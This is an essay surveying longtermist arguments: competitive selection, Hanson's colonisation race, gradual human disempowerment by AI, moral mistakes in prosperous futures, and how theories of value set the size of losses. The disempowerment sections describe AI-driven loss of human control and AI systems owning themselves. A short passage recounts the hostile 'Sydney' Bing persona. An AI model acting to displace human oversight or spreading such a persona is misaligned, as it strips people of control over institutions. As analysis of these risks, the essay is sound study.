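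Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, treats value erosion as a general category of risk, in which competition pushes people to give up anything they value, including privacy and equality, if it reduces their performance. He sees the common worry that companies racing to build AI will neglect safety as one example. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his 2015 paper on technological determinism as arguing that economic and military competition limits what can happen on a large scale, even if everybody is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. It also cites a 2024 paper on competition between states, which argues that under such pressure "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

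The spread of farming may be an example of competition making lives worse. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, but farming fed more people per square mile, and farmers took over most of the good land. In the last two centuries, by contrast, the richest and strongest countries have mostly treated their citizens comparatively well. Competition can therefore favour societies where people live better or worse, depending on the technology.

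### A race to colonise space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied the same reasoning to interstellar colonization. In his model, "seeds" travel to "oases" around stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds towards oases further out. Nobody can enforce property rights in an oasis before someone has settled it. Whatever the first colonists wanted, the colonists near the leading edge will eventually be those whose strategies give the highest sustainable average speed.

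This can happen without any colonist changing their mind. A colony that spends a century building concert halls launches its seeds a century late, and the next oases are taken by the time they arrive. According to Hanson's essay *The Great Filter*, colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. The "burning" in the earlier paper's title refers to what the leaders do to stay ahead. They use up a whole star system if that makes the next seeds slightly faster, which leaves less for anyone who would have lived there.

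*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the result assumes that settlers spread in short hops from star to star. This takes a great many generations, which gives selection time to work. If probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, there are few generations and the founders' intentions are more likely to survive. The strength of selection therefore depends on the range of probes that nobody has yet built.

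### Gradual disempowerment

These futures are a long way off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a similar process could begin much sooner, once AI systems can do most work better or more cheaply than people. In their account, this could happen without a sudden AI takeover, even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two things that keep institutions serving human interests. The first is deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that economies, states and cultures cannot run without people, so institutions that neglect people too badly tend to fail. They think this dependence matters more than deliberate action, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

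American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Shops stock coffee because people spend some of their wages on it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people; someone with a calculator still had to know what to calculate. AI could take over the rest as well. Wages would then stop being most people's source of income, and companies would produce for whoever had the money. Every company has reason to go along with this, because one that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect to vanish, which speeds up the replacement of workers.

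This erosion could start while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that human workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their human members' values less and less, important work could drift away from human values while humans still nominally do it.

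States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems provided the state's revenue and security, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens and could more easily stop them from rebelling. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI systems to tell them what laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

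Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, draws the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a good deal of oil money on their citizens. The Gulf monarchies do show that people can be comfortable and have very little say in government. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so it may matter a great deal whether democracy or oil wealth comes first.

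Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems can already write and spread ideas, and they may come to make up much of the audience. "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, did little damage but is a small early example of something that spread without benefiting the people who spread it. Users shared its conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the reports ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

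One institution might correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also work against people, as it did when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. Some corrections also replace one problem with another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend for money on a state that no longer depends on them.

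Disempowerment might be "relative", with people growing richer but controlling a shrinking share of the world. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little power in the states around them. Disempowerment might instead be "absolute", with people no longer able to afford land, energy or food. The difference is enormous for anyone alive at the time, but on a linear view it matters little for the long run, as with survival after an AI takeover.

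Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, personally guesses that there is a 50% chance of humanity gradually handing over control in a way that ends in extinction. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their jobs and influence going would organise, strike and vote for restrictions, which could slow or reverse the process. This is a fair objection to a scenario that assumes almost no resistance. But protest in one country does not remove the pressure from countries that carry on, so it has to succeed in many places at once.

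### Could owners and voters stay in charge?

Several readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* raised a simpler objection. AI-run companies would still have shareholders, who could replace the managers if they spent the profits on something no human wanted. Shareholders could also ask their own AI advisers to warn them well before that. Voters could do the same with governments. As long as AI systems do what their owners want, the argument seems to lead to entrenched power for a few people rather than to a world that serves nobody. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on companies run by AI but owned by humans, likewise predicts that owners would resist the use of company assets for an AI system's own whims.

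Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep their shares and votes, but argue that these would count for less and less. AI companies would operate too fast and on too large and complicated a scale for their owners to supervise, and some AI systems might in effect own themselves. Voters would choose between politicians who no longer understood the government they led. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

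The aristocrats lost to other people, however, so the example shows only that a particular group of owners can fall behind, not that all owners can. The argument about speed is better, but owners could use AI systems to supervise. A company's shareholders could decide only how its profits are ultimately used and let AI make every other decision, which need not slow the company down.

Much then depends on whether owners can reliably give their own goals to AI systems, and on how much doing so slows them down. A careful company that has to spend one extra month, only once, checking its AI's goals stays a month behind its competitors. If it has to spend an extra month on every new generation of AI, it falls further behind each time, and companies that skip the checks eventually own nearly everything.

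### How much competition could destroy

Suppose first that everyone wants roughly the right things, but rivalry uses up 30% of all resources forever, on weapons, guards and lawsuits. On a linear view, where value is proportional to resources, the future is worth 0.7, so the severity is 0.3. On a bounded view, where value has a ceiling, the loss is zero if the other 70% of resources is enough to reach that ceiling.

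Suppose two groups each start with half of all resources. The Savourers spend a tenth of their income on things worth having and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 1.8% a year. The Expanders reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 2% a year, but nothing they want has any value. When growth ends, each group uses what it owns as it likes. On a linear view, the future is worth roughly the Savourers' share of resources at that point, since the value they enjoyed earlier is tiny by comparison.

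| Years of growth | Savourers' share | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 45% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.98 |

All these figures are invented, but they show why selection is more dangerous than waste. Spending a tenth of income on good things eventually leads to a far greater loss of value than losing 30% of everything to rivalry, because the difference in growth compounds. The calculation also assumes that the Savourers don't change, but some will spend slightly less than a tenth and outgrow the rest. If this continues until nobody wants the good things, the severity is 1 on both linear and bounded views. If the Savourers merely become a small minority, the severity may be low on a bounded view, because 2% of such vast resources could still support a splendid civilisation.

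### Compete first, enjoy later

The Savourers lose ground only because they spend early. If they reinvested everything until growth ended, they would keep their half. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, made this argument in reply to Hanson. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians can spread almost exactly as fast if they behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then create the lives they care about.

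Remembering what they care about slows the Eudaimonians very little. A probe that can build a colony must carry huge databases anyway, and instructions for what to do once the race is over might add a billionth to their size. Shulman supposes that this slows travel by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts have gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is far less than the random differences caused by the spacing of stars.

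In an endless universe, even that gap would eventually be decisive. But the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach, so the race ends. The Eudaimonians' goals, stored as digital files, are much less likely to mutate than an animal's genes. And as the last free galaxies fill up, the Eudaimonians gain less and less from using up resources to expand faster, so they can stop doing it. If they split the reachable universe evenly with their competitors and little was wasted, the result would be half as good as having all of it.

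This is a strong reply to Hanson's model, but it works only if the Eudaimonians can hold the systems they settle against Locusts who never stop fighting, and if their probes have the goals their makers intended. The strategy also takes extraordinary patience, though that may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

Putting off what one values in order to compete is harder for people on Earth in the coming decades than for a space probe, which can wait a billion years. People have to eat in the meantime, and few would give up friendship and leisure to protect their descendants' share of the galaxies. They would need AI systems to compete for them, and those systems might not do so faithfully.

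### What coordination would have to achieve

For people who cannot wait, the alternative is to change the rules so that they can care about other things without falling behind. In the example above, a 10% tax on the Expanders' income would cut their growth to 1.8% and keep the two shares constant. Bostrom considered such taxes and subsidies, and argued that they would need a single authority or agreement above all the competitors, such as a world government or a shared moral code with the means to enforce itself. Hanson (2008) thinks our descendants' character will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

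The rule would have to cover nearly everyone. If Expanders with 1% of all resources escaped the tax, they would own more than half after about 2,300 years, which gives the others plenty of time to notice. AI could make the gap in growth rates much wider. If the exempt group's resources grew by 20% a year and everyone else's by 10%, the exempt group would own more than half after only about 53 years.

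Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They regard these mostly as stopgaps. Each one reduces output somewhat, and the more it does so, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that adopts these measures on its own could fall behind countries whose people have already lost their influence. They also propose AI delegates that could bargain on people's behalf as fast as the institutions around them operate, but they say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

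*Position* argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens, because afterwards they would have little reason to start. In space, action should likewise come before the ships leave. Hanson's race rewards speed because whoever arrives first claims a star's resources, so an enforceable agreement on who owns which stars would remove most of the reason to burn one to reach the next.

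## Moral mistakes in a prosperous future

Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that kept slaves, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty. Often even the victims did not see that this was wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these practices came from what people believed, not from a shortage of resources, so greater wealth alone need not have ended them. They think a rich, free and contented civilisation could make equally serious mistakes and miss most of the achievable value without anyone noticing.

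The present world is already seriously flawed according to many moral views. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. People who care equally about everyone on Earth point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress farming, in which tens of billions of animals live in misery every year. That suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They argue that one flaw can destroy much of a society's value, and that people living with the flaw may think it normal. They don't claim that today's world is worse than extinction on any of these views.

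### Common-sense utopia

Perhaps wealth and technology will remove such flaws without anyone aiming at the best possible world. Moorhouse and MacAskill test this hope with their "common-sense utopia", a happy and peaceful civilisation of a hundred billion people. Its people can join many different groups and cultures, science advances safely, and animals and digital minds suffer little. Someone with the outlook they call "easygoing liberalism" would consider this future at least mostly great, because its people live as they want to.

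*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, compares having this utopia for certain with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. It concludes that the strong intuition in favour of the utopia is wrong. But someone can refuse the gamble and still agree with most of the argument. Refusing implies only that the utopia is worth more than 10% as much as the best-case future. A person who values it at 20% would refuse while believing that it loses 80% of the achievable value.

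They explain the intuition partly by the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency to think life would be nearly perfect if we had some particular thing, and then to want more once we have it. People who grew used to common-sense utopia might likewise come to see how much better things could be. This is weak evidence, because people may also underrate good things they are used to.

### Four mistakes

The first mistake is choosing the wrong population size. Suppose a civilisation can support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 10 each (the figures are invented). On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better, so choosing the smaller one loses 90% of the value. A critical-level view counts only wellbeing above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall. With a threshold of 20, the smaller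 population scores 8 trillion and the larger one minus 100 trillion, which is far worse than having no people. Variable-value views, the simplest of which comes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, give each extra person less weight as the population grows. If value is average wellbeing multiplied by the square root of the population, the two options are equal.

Nobody in the smaller population would have reason to complain, since adding people would not make them better off. The length of lives also matters. Digital workers who live happily for an hour and then shut down would add value on the total view, but on a critical-level view each of those lives might fall below the threshold and make the world worse.

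A civilisation could also treat its digital minds wrongly. If people own them like any other software, these minds might have much worse lives than they could have had, which would be an enormous loss if their wellbeing matters. People who think death is bad in itself would object to switching them off, and people who think it wrong to own a being with moral status would object to owning them even if the minds enjoyed their work. Someone who is sure that software cannot be conscious would see no loss to the minds themselves.

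Giving digital minds full rights is not a safe choice either. Suppose ten billion humans share the vote with a million digital minds whose number doubles every year. The digital minds would be the majority within 14 years. If human values are distinctively important, as some people think, the result might lose almost everything worthwhile. In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited Effective Altruism Forum readers to question Moorhouse, who described a disagreement about how human a great future must be in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Some people think it must be recognisably human, while others think it must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different beings in charge. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes, so they may not discover how deeply they disagree until the risk of those catastrophes has passed.

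Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only conscious experience counts. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference-satisfactionists think that a life goes well when you get what you want. Today all three theories recommend much the same things, such as health, education and money. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this is because philosophers built all three to fit the same intuitions about familiar cases. The theories could still diverge widely in unfamiliar cases.

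An advanced civilisation could design minds for which theories of wellbeing give very different results. It might fill the galaxy with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but never learn, choose or love anything. A hedonist could think this nearly ideal, while an objective-list theorist might see almost no value in it. If the civilisation instead created people who strive, understand and make friends, the hedonist might think it had wasted most of its resources. A preference-satisfactionist would judge either future by how well it satisfied its inhabitants' preferences, which their designers could also have chosen.

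The last of the four mistakes is to divide up space badly. MacAskill thinks a first-come rule, which could leave a few groups with nearly everything, is reasonably likely to prevail by default. He also thinks politicians may have only a few years between taking the subject seriously and the start of settlement. Giving everyone alive an equal share would avoid concentrating ownership in a few groups. But if people could not easily trade their shares, many galaxies would belong to people who had no use for them or would use them to do harm.

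Some environmentalists, and people who care mainly about suffering, might prefer to keep most of space as an untouched nature reserve. Anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces would think the reserve loses most of the possible value. But on views where total value has an upper limit that one good solar system could nearly reach, leaving the rest of space empty loses very little.

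Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible mistakes. A civilisation might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs, or fill the universe with identical copies of one excellent life when variety is part of what matters. It might also be too impatient. Suppose people in 2100 discount future value by 2% a year, and can gain one unit of value next year by giving up half a unit every year from 2300 until a million years have passed. They accept because the discounted loss is less than half the gain, and the future loses about half a million units. In a similar example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, the losses start in 2250, but at 2% the discounted loss would then exceed the gain.

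### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how a single mistake could do so much damage. In the model, the value of the future is the product of N factors, each of which might stand for how well civilisation does on one issue, such as its treatment of digital minds. Each factor is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As in Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile, one factor near zero makes the total value near zero, however high the others are.

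The mean of each factor is ½, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The expected value of the future is therefore

½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2^−N

With five factors this is 1/32, or about 0.03. The 75th percentile is 0.034, so three quarters of all futures score lower than that.

We divide these scores by the score of the best feasible future, so that the best feasible future is worth 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile for this, which is about 0.48, although they define "best feasible" by the 99.99th percentile everywhere else. That makes the expected value of the future 0.031/0.48, or 6.5%, of the value of the best. Using the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64, lowers the figure to 4.9%. In this model, about one future in 160 is mostly great.

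The only reason to use five factors, or to spread their values evenly between 0 and 1, is convenience. The evidence for multiplying the factors comes from analogies. Individual wealth is distributed roughly as we would expect if it were the product of several things, such as talent and luck. Similarly, someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money who has severe depression may have a life much closer to the average than to the best.

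The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Its figures follow from the stated assumptions and are not estimates of what will actually happen.

| Five factors | Mean | 99.99th percentile | Mean as a fraction of the best | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 13% |
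| No factor below 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 8% |
| Averaged, not multiplied | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 62% |
| One factor between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.4% |

Correlation is plausible because a society wise enough to get one of these questions right will probably do better on the others. If all five scores are always equal, the mean rises from 1/32 to 1/6, which MacAskill notes is more than five times higher, even though the average score on each factor is unchanged. But if the factors were correlated all along, the best feasible future is better too, so the expected fraction of the best rises only from 0.05 to 0.17.

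MacAskill draws from this the uncomfortable conclusion that it could be better for one person to make every important decision than for many people to make one each, even if that person did somewhat worse on each. In the five-factor model, a single ruler could score 28% lower on every factor and still match the average result of separate decisions. He finds the argument intriguing, but given the terrible record of centralised power, he wants people to investigate it much more before anyone acts on it.

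The example of the depressed person fits a model with floors better than the original model. Friends and good health still make such a life better than nothing, so the bad factor lowers its value without bringing it close to zero. If no factor can fall below 0.5, the expected fraction is 0.29. Someone who thinks that mistakes add up, so that the wrong policy on space doesn't reduce the value of happy lives on Earth, should use the average and will expect more than half the value of the best future. The result therefore depends far more on how the factors combine than on whether we use the 99.9th or the 99.99th percentile.

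### Hundreds of factors, and negative ones

The expected fraction also depends on the number of factors, and with ten it falls to about 1%. One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that a future so fragile would also be very hard to improve. Correcting one mistake would leave many others, and might raise the future's value only from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth. There would be much more to gain in worlds where wisdom and wealth lead people to get most things right and the main danger is a disruption, such as a permanent dictator who rules on a whim.

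Moorhouse, who co-wrote the essay and posts on the forum as finm, replied that this is right for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. He said people could also concentrate on cases where society has got everything right except one thing. He added that making the factors more correlated would raise the expected value, and that preventing the reader's dictatorship might be one way to do that.

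Another critic thought the model implied more than Moorhouse and MacAskill admit. With hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth something like 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, and improving it could then be astronomically more important than ensuring survival. This follows if a near-best future has almost perfect scores. But Moorhouse and MacAskill's best feasible future is only the 99.99th percentile, which is far from perfect when there are so many factors. With 100 factors, it is only about ten times the mean. With 200, the mean exceeds the 99.99th percentile by a factor of roughly 400,000, because nearly all the expected value comes from even rarer, better futures. A reader of the summary had wondered whether most of the value might lie in the top 0.01% of futures. In this model it does once there are enough factors, and the scale then stops being useful.

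The same critic considered it a major mistake to rule out negative factors. A civilisation could spread suffering wild animals across the universe, or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds, and the result could be worse than extinction. If one of the five factors can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the expected value drops from 0.031 to zero, and half of all futures are worse than extinction. The model would not work if two factors could be negative, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

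In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely or worth ignoring. That is a fair reason in an essay about making good futures better, but the omission means that the model's mean is not an estimate of the expected value of the future.

### Aiming at the best future or improving the likely one

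Moorhouse also worried that the scale could give the wrong impression. A future worth 0.00001 could contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than the world has ever had, even though the number makes it sound barren.

Another reader asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that, according to the essays, humanity will probably miss. The reader suggested that it might be wiser to look for futures that are very good, fairly easy to reach and hard to lose. Moorhouse agreed that the plan with the highest chance of a great future could be a bad one, such as giving someone total power and hoping that they decide well. He thinks of aiming for great futures as a rule of thumb for raising expected value, and adds that even the plan with the highest expected value is not always right. He hopes that both approaches will lead to similar actions in practice, such as preventing extreme concentrations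 of power. The reader recommended *The Tyranny of the Ideal* by the philosopher Gerald Gaus, which describes cases where the two approaches conflict because the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

Moorhouse does not think the easygoing position is hopeless. Someone might be satisfied as long as their own part of the universe is as they want it and nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere, and they might expect to secure both through trade. Others may trust later generations to work out what is valuable.

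Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to a related idea of MacAskill's, an imagined map that gives every possible kind of experience a score. It argues that people find out what is worth caring about by living their own lives, and that no planner can assemble that knowledge for them. If so, nobody today could list the right factors, let alone score a future on them. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

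## How theories of value set the size of the loss

Suppose humanity flourishes in the solar system for a billion years and never leaves it. A hundred billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, so about 10¹⁸ people have excellent lives. Suppose also that the best feasible future has equally good civilisations around all 10²² or so star systems within reach, which makes 10⁴⁰ lives. Two people can agree on every fact about both futures, yet one may say that staying in the solar system loses 1% of the achievable value and the other 99.99%, because they have different theories of how value grows as good lives are added.

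### Linear views

On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to size, the smaller future is worth 1/10²² as much as the larger one. If the best feasible future had only ten thousand civilisations like the one in the smaller future, the loss would still be 99.99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that even an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

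Linear views rest on separability, the principle that each region of space and time contributes to total value independently of what happens elsewhere. A happy planet adds the same amount of value whether it is the first or the trillionth. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, but someone could count knowledge or friendship the same way.

On a linear view, the value of a future is roughly the share of resources that civilisation controls, multiplied by how efficiently it turns them into value compared with the best possible use. A civilisation with 70% of the resources and 70% efficiency scores 0.49 and just fails to be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that a mostly-great future needs almost all resources and almost exactly the best use of them. That is a little too strong, since 80% of each would be enough. But a civilisation that does very badly on one factor cannot make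 up for it with the other, even if it settles all the galaxies and only uses them badly.

Separability also implies that resources have a best use, which civilisation should repeat as often as possible. If regions don't affect each other's value, the arrangement that yields the most value per unit of resources in one place does so everywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement could be as large as a planet that lasts for ages, or as small as a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Someone who objects to a universe of copies because of the repetition itself rejects separability.

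Even for a total utilitarian, extra galaxies might become less useful. If the aim were to create infinite value, people would try the most promising methods first, and each further galaxy would add less to the chance of success. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the target would still be narrow, because civilisation would have to devote itself to a very unusual project.

Critics usually object that linear views are fanatical, meaning that tiny chances of enormous value outweigh everything else. With the numbers above, a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is about 10¹⁷ times as valuable on a linear view as a guarantee of the solar-system civilisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that something seems wrong with this ranking, whether or not anyone would act on it.

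### Bounded views

A ceiling on value avoids this. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a simple version, in which

V = f(total wellbeing)

and f always rises but levels off towards an upper limit. An easy function to calculate with is

V = W / (W + h)

where W is the number of excellent lives, h is the number that would bring the world halfway to the ceiling, and the ceiling is 1. The table shows how much the solar-system civilisation loses for several invented values of h. The last column counts the roughly 10¹¹ people born so far as if all their lives had been excellent.

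| Lives needed to get halfway to the ceiling | Loss from never leaving the solar system | Share of the ceiling already reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | practically none | 91% |
| 10¹² | practically none | 9% |
| 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10¹⁸ | 50% | practically none |
| 10²² | 99.99% | practically none |
| No ceiling (linear view) | practically everything | – |

With h at 10¹⁶, great futures are easy to reach. Humanity can waste most of space, or use it inefficiently, and still come close to the ceiling. If it settled every star but used their resources only a thousandth as well as possible, it would still have the equivalent of 10³⁷ excellent lives, far more than it needs to get that close. This fits the common intuition that a happy and peaceful world would already have much of the value worth having.

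But MacAskill and Assadi point out that the ceiling must be low enough for most futures to come close to it, and high enough that the world is not close to it already. If h were 10¹⁰, most of the possible value would already exist, and there would be little reason to care about the long-run future. In this example, h has to lie between about 10¹² and 10¹⁶ for a good solar system to be nearly ideal and history to be nearly negligible. Someone who sets the ceiling by their intuitions about utopia will probably put it in that range, but it is hard to give any other reason for putting it there.

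A bounded view also violates separability, so the value of what we do depends on people we will never affect. If h is again 10¹⁶, humanity's 10¹⁸ lives seem to add 0.99 to the value of the universe. If astronomers then discovered that a distant alien civilisation had already had 10¹⁸ excellent lives, humanity's lives would turn out to add only 0.005, because the alien lives had already brought the total value close to its upper bound. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that the welfare of aliens or ancient societies should affect what it is best to do today.

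If there are enough aliens, the view becomes linear in practice. A curve that levels off looks almost straight over a short enough stretch, and humanity can affect only a very short stretch if the universe already contains an enormous amount of value. Suppose there are 10⁵⁰ excellent lives elsewhere. Both of humanity's possible futures then add very little, but the larger one adds 10²² times as much as the smaller. Staying in the solar system therefore loses almost all the value humanity could add, although the same theory put the loss at 1% when humanity was alone. The universe may be far larger than the part we can observe, so many alien civilisations could exist. If there are infinitely many, the formula breaks down, because the universe's value is at the ceiling whatever humanity does.

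### Bounding the difference humanity makes

Defenders of a ceiling can avoid this problem by applying it to the difference humanity makes to the universe rather than to the value of the whole universe. Only what happens within humanity's domain, which Moorhouse and MacAskill compare to one bubble rising from the ocean floor, then counts towards the ceiling. The solar-system civilisation therefore loses 1% again, however many aliens there are.

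This version can favour an option that is worse for the universe as a whole. Suppose distant aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. With option A, humanity adds 10 units either way, so the total is 10 or 20. With option B, humanity adds 21 units if the aliens produced nothing and 0 if they produced 10, so the total is 21 or 10. Both options give a 50% chance of 10, and B's other possible total is higher than A's. But if the value of humanity's contribution levels off towards a ceiling of 1, reaching half of that at 5 units, A has an expected value of 0.67 and B has 0.40. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a violation of stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some.

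Even if someone accepts this, a great future may not be easy to reach, depending on how they combine good and bad. One method applies the levelling-off function to the good things and the bad things separately and then subtracts. Suppose humanity settles all 10²² star systems, and one of them contains 10¹⁸ lives that are each as bad as the lives elsewhere are good. The good lives bring the first score almost to 1, but the bad ones bring the second to 0.99, so that one system cancels nearly all the value of the rest and leaves the whole future worth about 0.01.

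The other method subtracts the bad lives from the good ones, then applies the function to the difference. The same future then scores almost 1, which seems much more sensible. But if a million galaxies of suffering exactly balanced a million galaxies of happiness, the future would be worth nothing, and adding one happy solar system would raise its value to 0.99. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale-tipping" and think such a tiny change should never turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

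In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader's proposal for avoiding scale-tipping turned out to be a version of Ng's variable-value view, with a limit on how much population size can count. One extra happy solar system barely changes the population's average or size, so it cannot tip the scale. The reader accepted the reply that such a view still violates separability and has to count only the difference humanity makes.

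Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that great futures are easy to reach only on a narrow range of theories, all with serious problems. They show convincingly that the range is narrow, but a narrow range of theories can still deserve a lot of credence. Every theory in this debate has some implication that seems absurd, and preferring a minute chance of a vast future to a certain utopia is at least as hard to accept as scale-tipping. Bounded views also have trouble with very bad futures, since it is hard to believe that beyond some amount, more suffering hardly matters.

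### How much better are the best uses of resources?

On a linear view, a civilisation that has settled every star may still lose almost all the value it could have created if the best use of its resources is far better than the uses it chooses. MacAskill and Assadi use "extremity of the best" for the claim that such a gap exists, and "valorium" for whatever yields the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, for example, valorium is whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

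*Beyond Existential Risk* makes the claim precise by comparing two averages. MacAskill and Assadi rate the ways future civilisations might use resources by value per unit of resources, and weight each by how likely it is. The first average covers ordinary good uses, which have positive value but are less than 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The second covers the best uses, which are at least 90% as efficient as the very best. The claim is true if the first average is less than a thousandth of the second. A civilisation that put all its resources to ordinary good uses would then score less than about 0.001 on a linear view. If the gap were only tenfold, it would score about 0.1.

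Some people's reports suggest that the best experiences are worth vastly more than ordinary life. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky described moments, connected with his epilepsy, of such happiness that one could give ten years of life for a few seconds of it. If "a few" means five, those seconds were worth about 60 million times as much as the same length of ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would really have made the trade.

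Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy asked people in a survey how much more intense their most intense experience was than their second most intense. More than half said at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. If intensity followed a power law, this answer would imply that experiences ten times as intense are only about ten times as rare, which is a very heavy tail. But people may not be able to measure remembered feelings on such a scale, and may say "twice as intense" when they mean little more than "clearly more intense".

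Research on perception suggests smaller differences. According to the Weber–Fechner law, the perceived strength of a light or sound grows with the logarithm of its physical strength, so each doubling adds the same amount, and a thousandfold increase equals only about ten doublings. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. MacAskill and Assadi observe that this could be true within each kind of experience even if some kinds are far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby may still be thousands of times better than eating ice cream.

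MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is only a thousand times better than the best human one should choose the first option. They think most people will choose it or be unsure, which is weak evidence against a larger gap, since nobody can imagine the second option.

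Evolution is a reason to think that the best human experiences fall far short of the best possible ones. An animal can die within minutes, but nothing that happens in a few minutes can help its reproduction nearly as much as death harms it. Natural selection therefore favored the capacity for agony more strongly than the capacity for equally intense joy. Minds with a different history might be capable of joy as intense as our worst pain.

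If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, rather than in the quality of your experience, the size of the gap depends on how to compare the desires of different beings. A being that wants a wonderful life a thousand times more strongly than we want ours may gain a thousand times as much from getting it, or it may just be harder to satisfy. People who think appreciating beauty is good in itself have no obvious way to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset.

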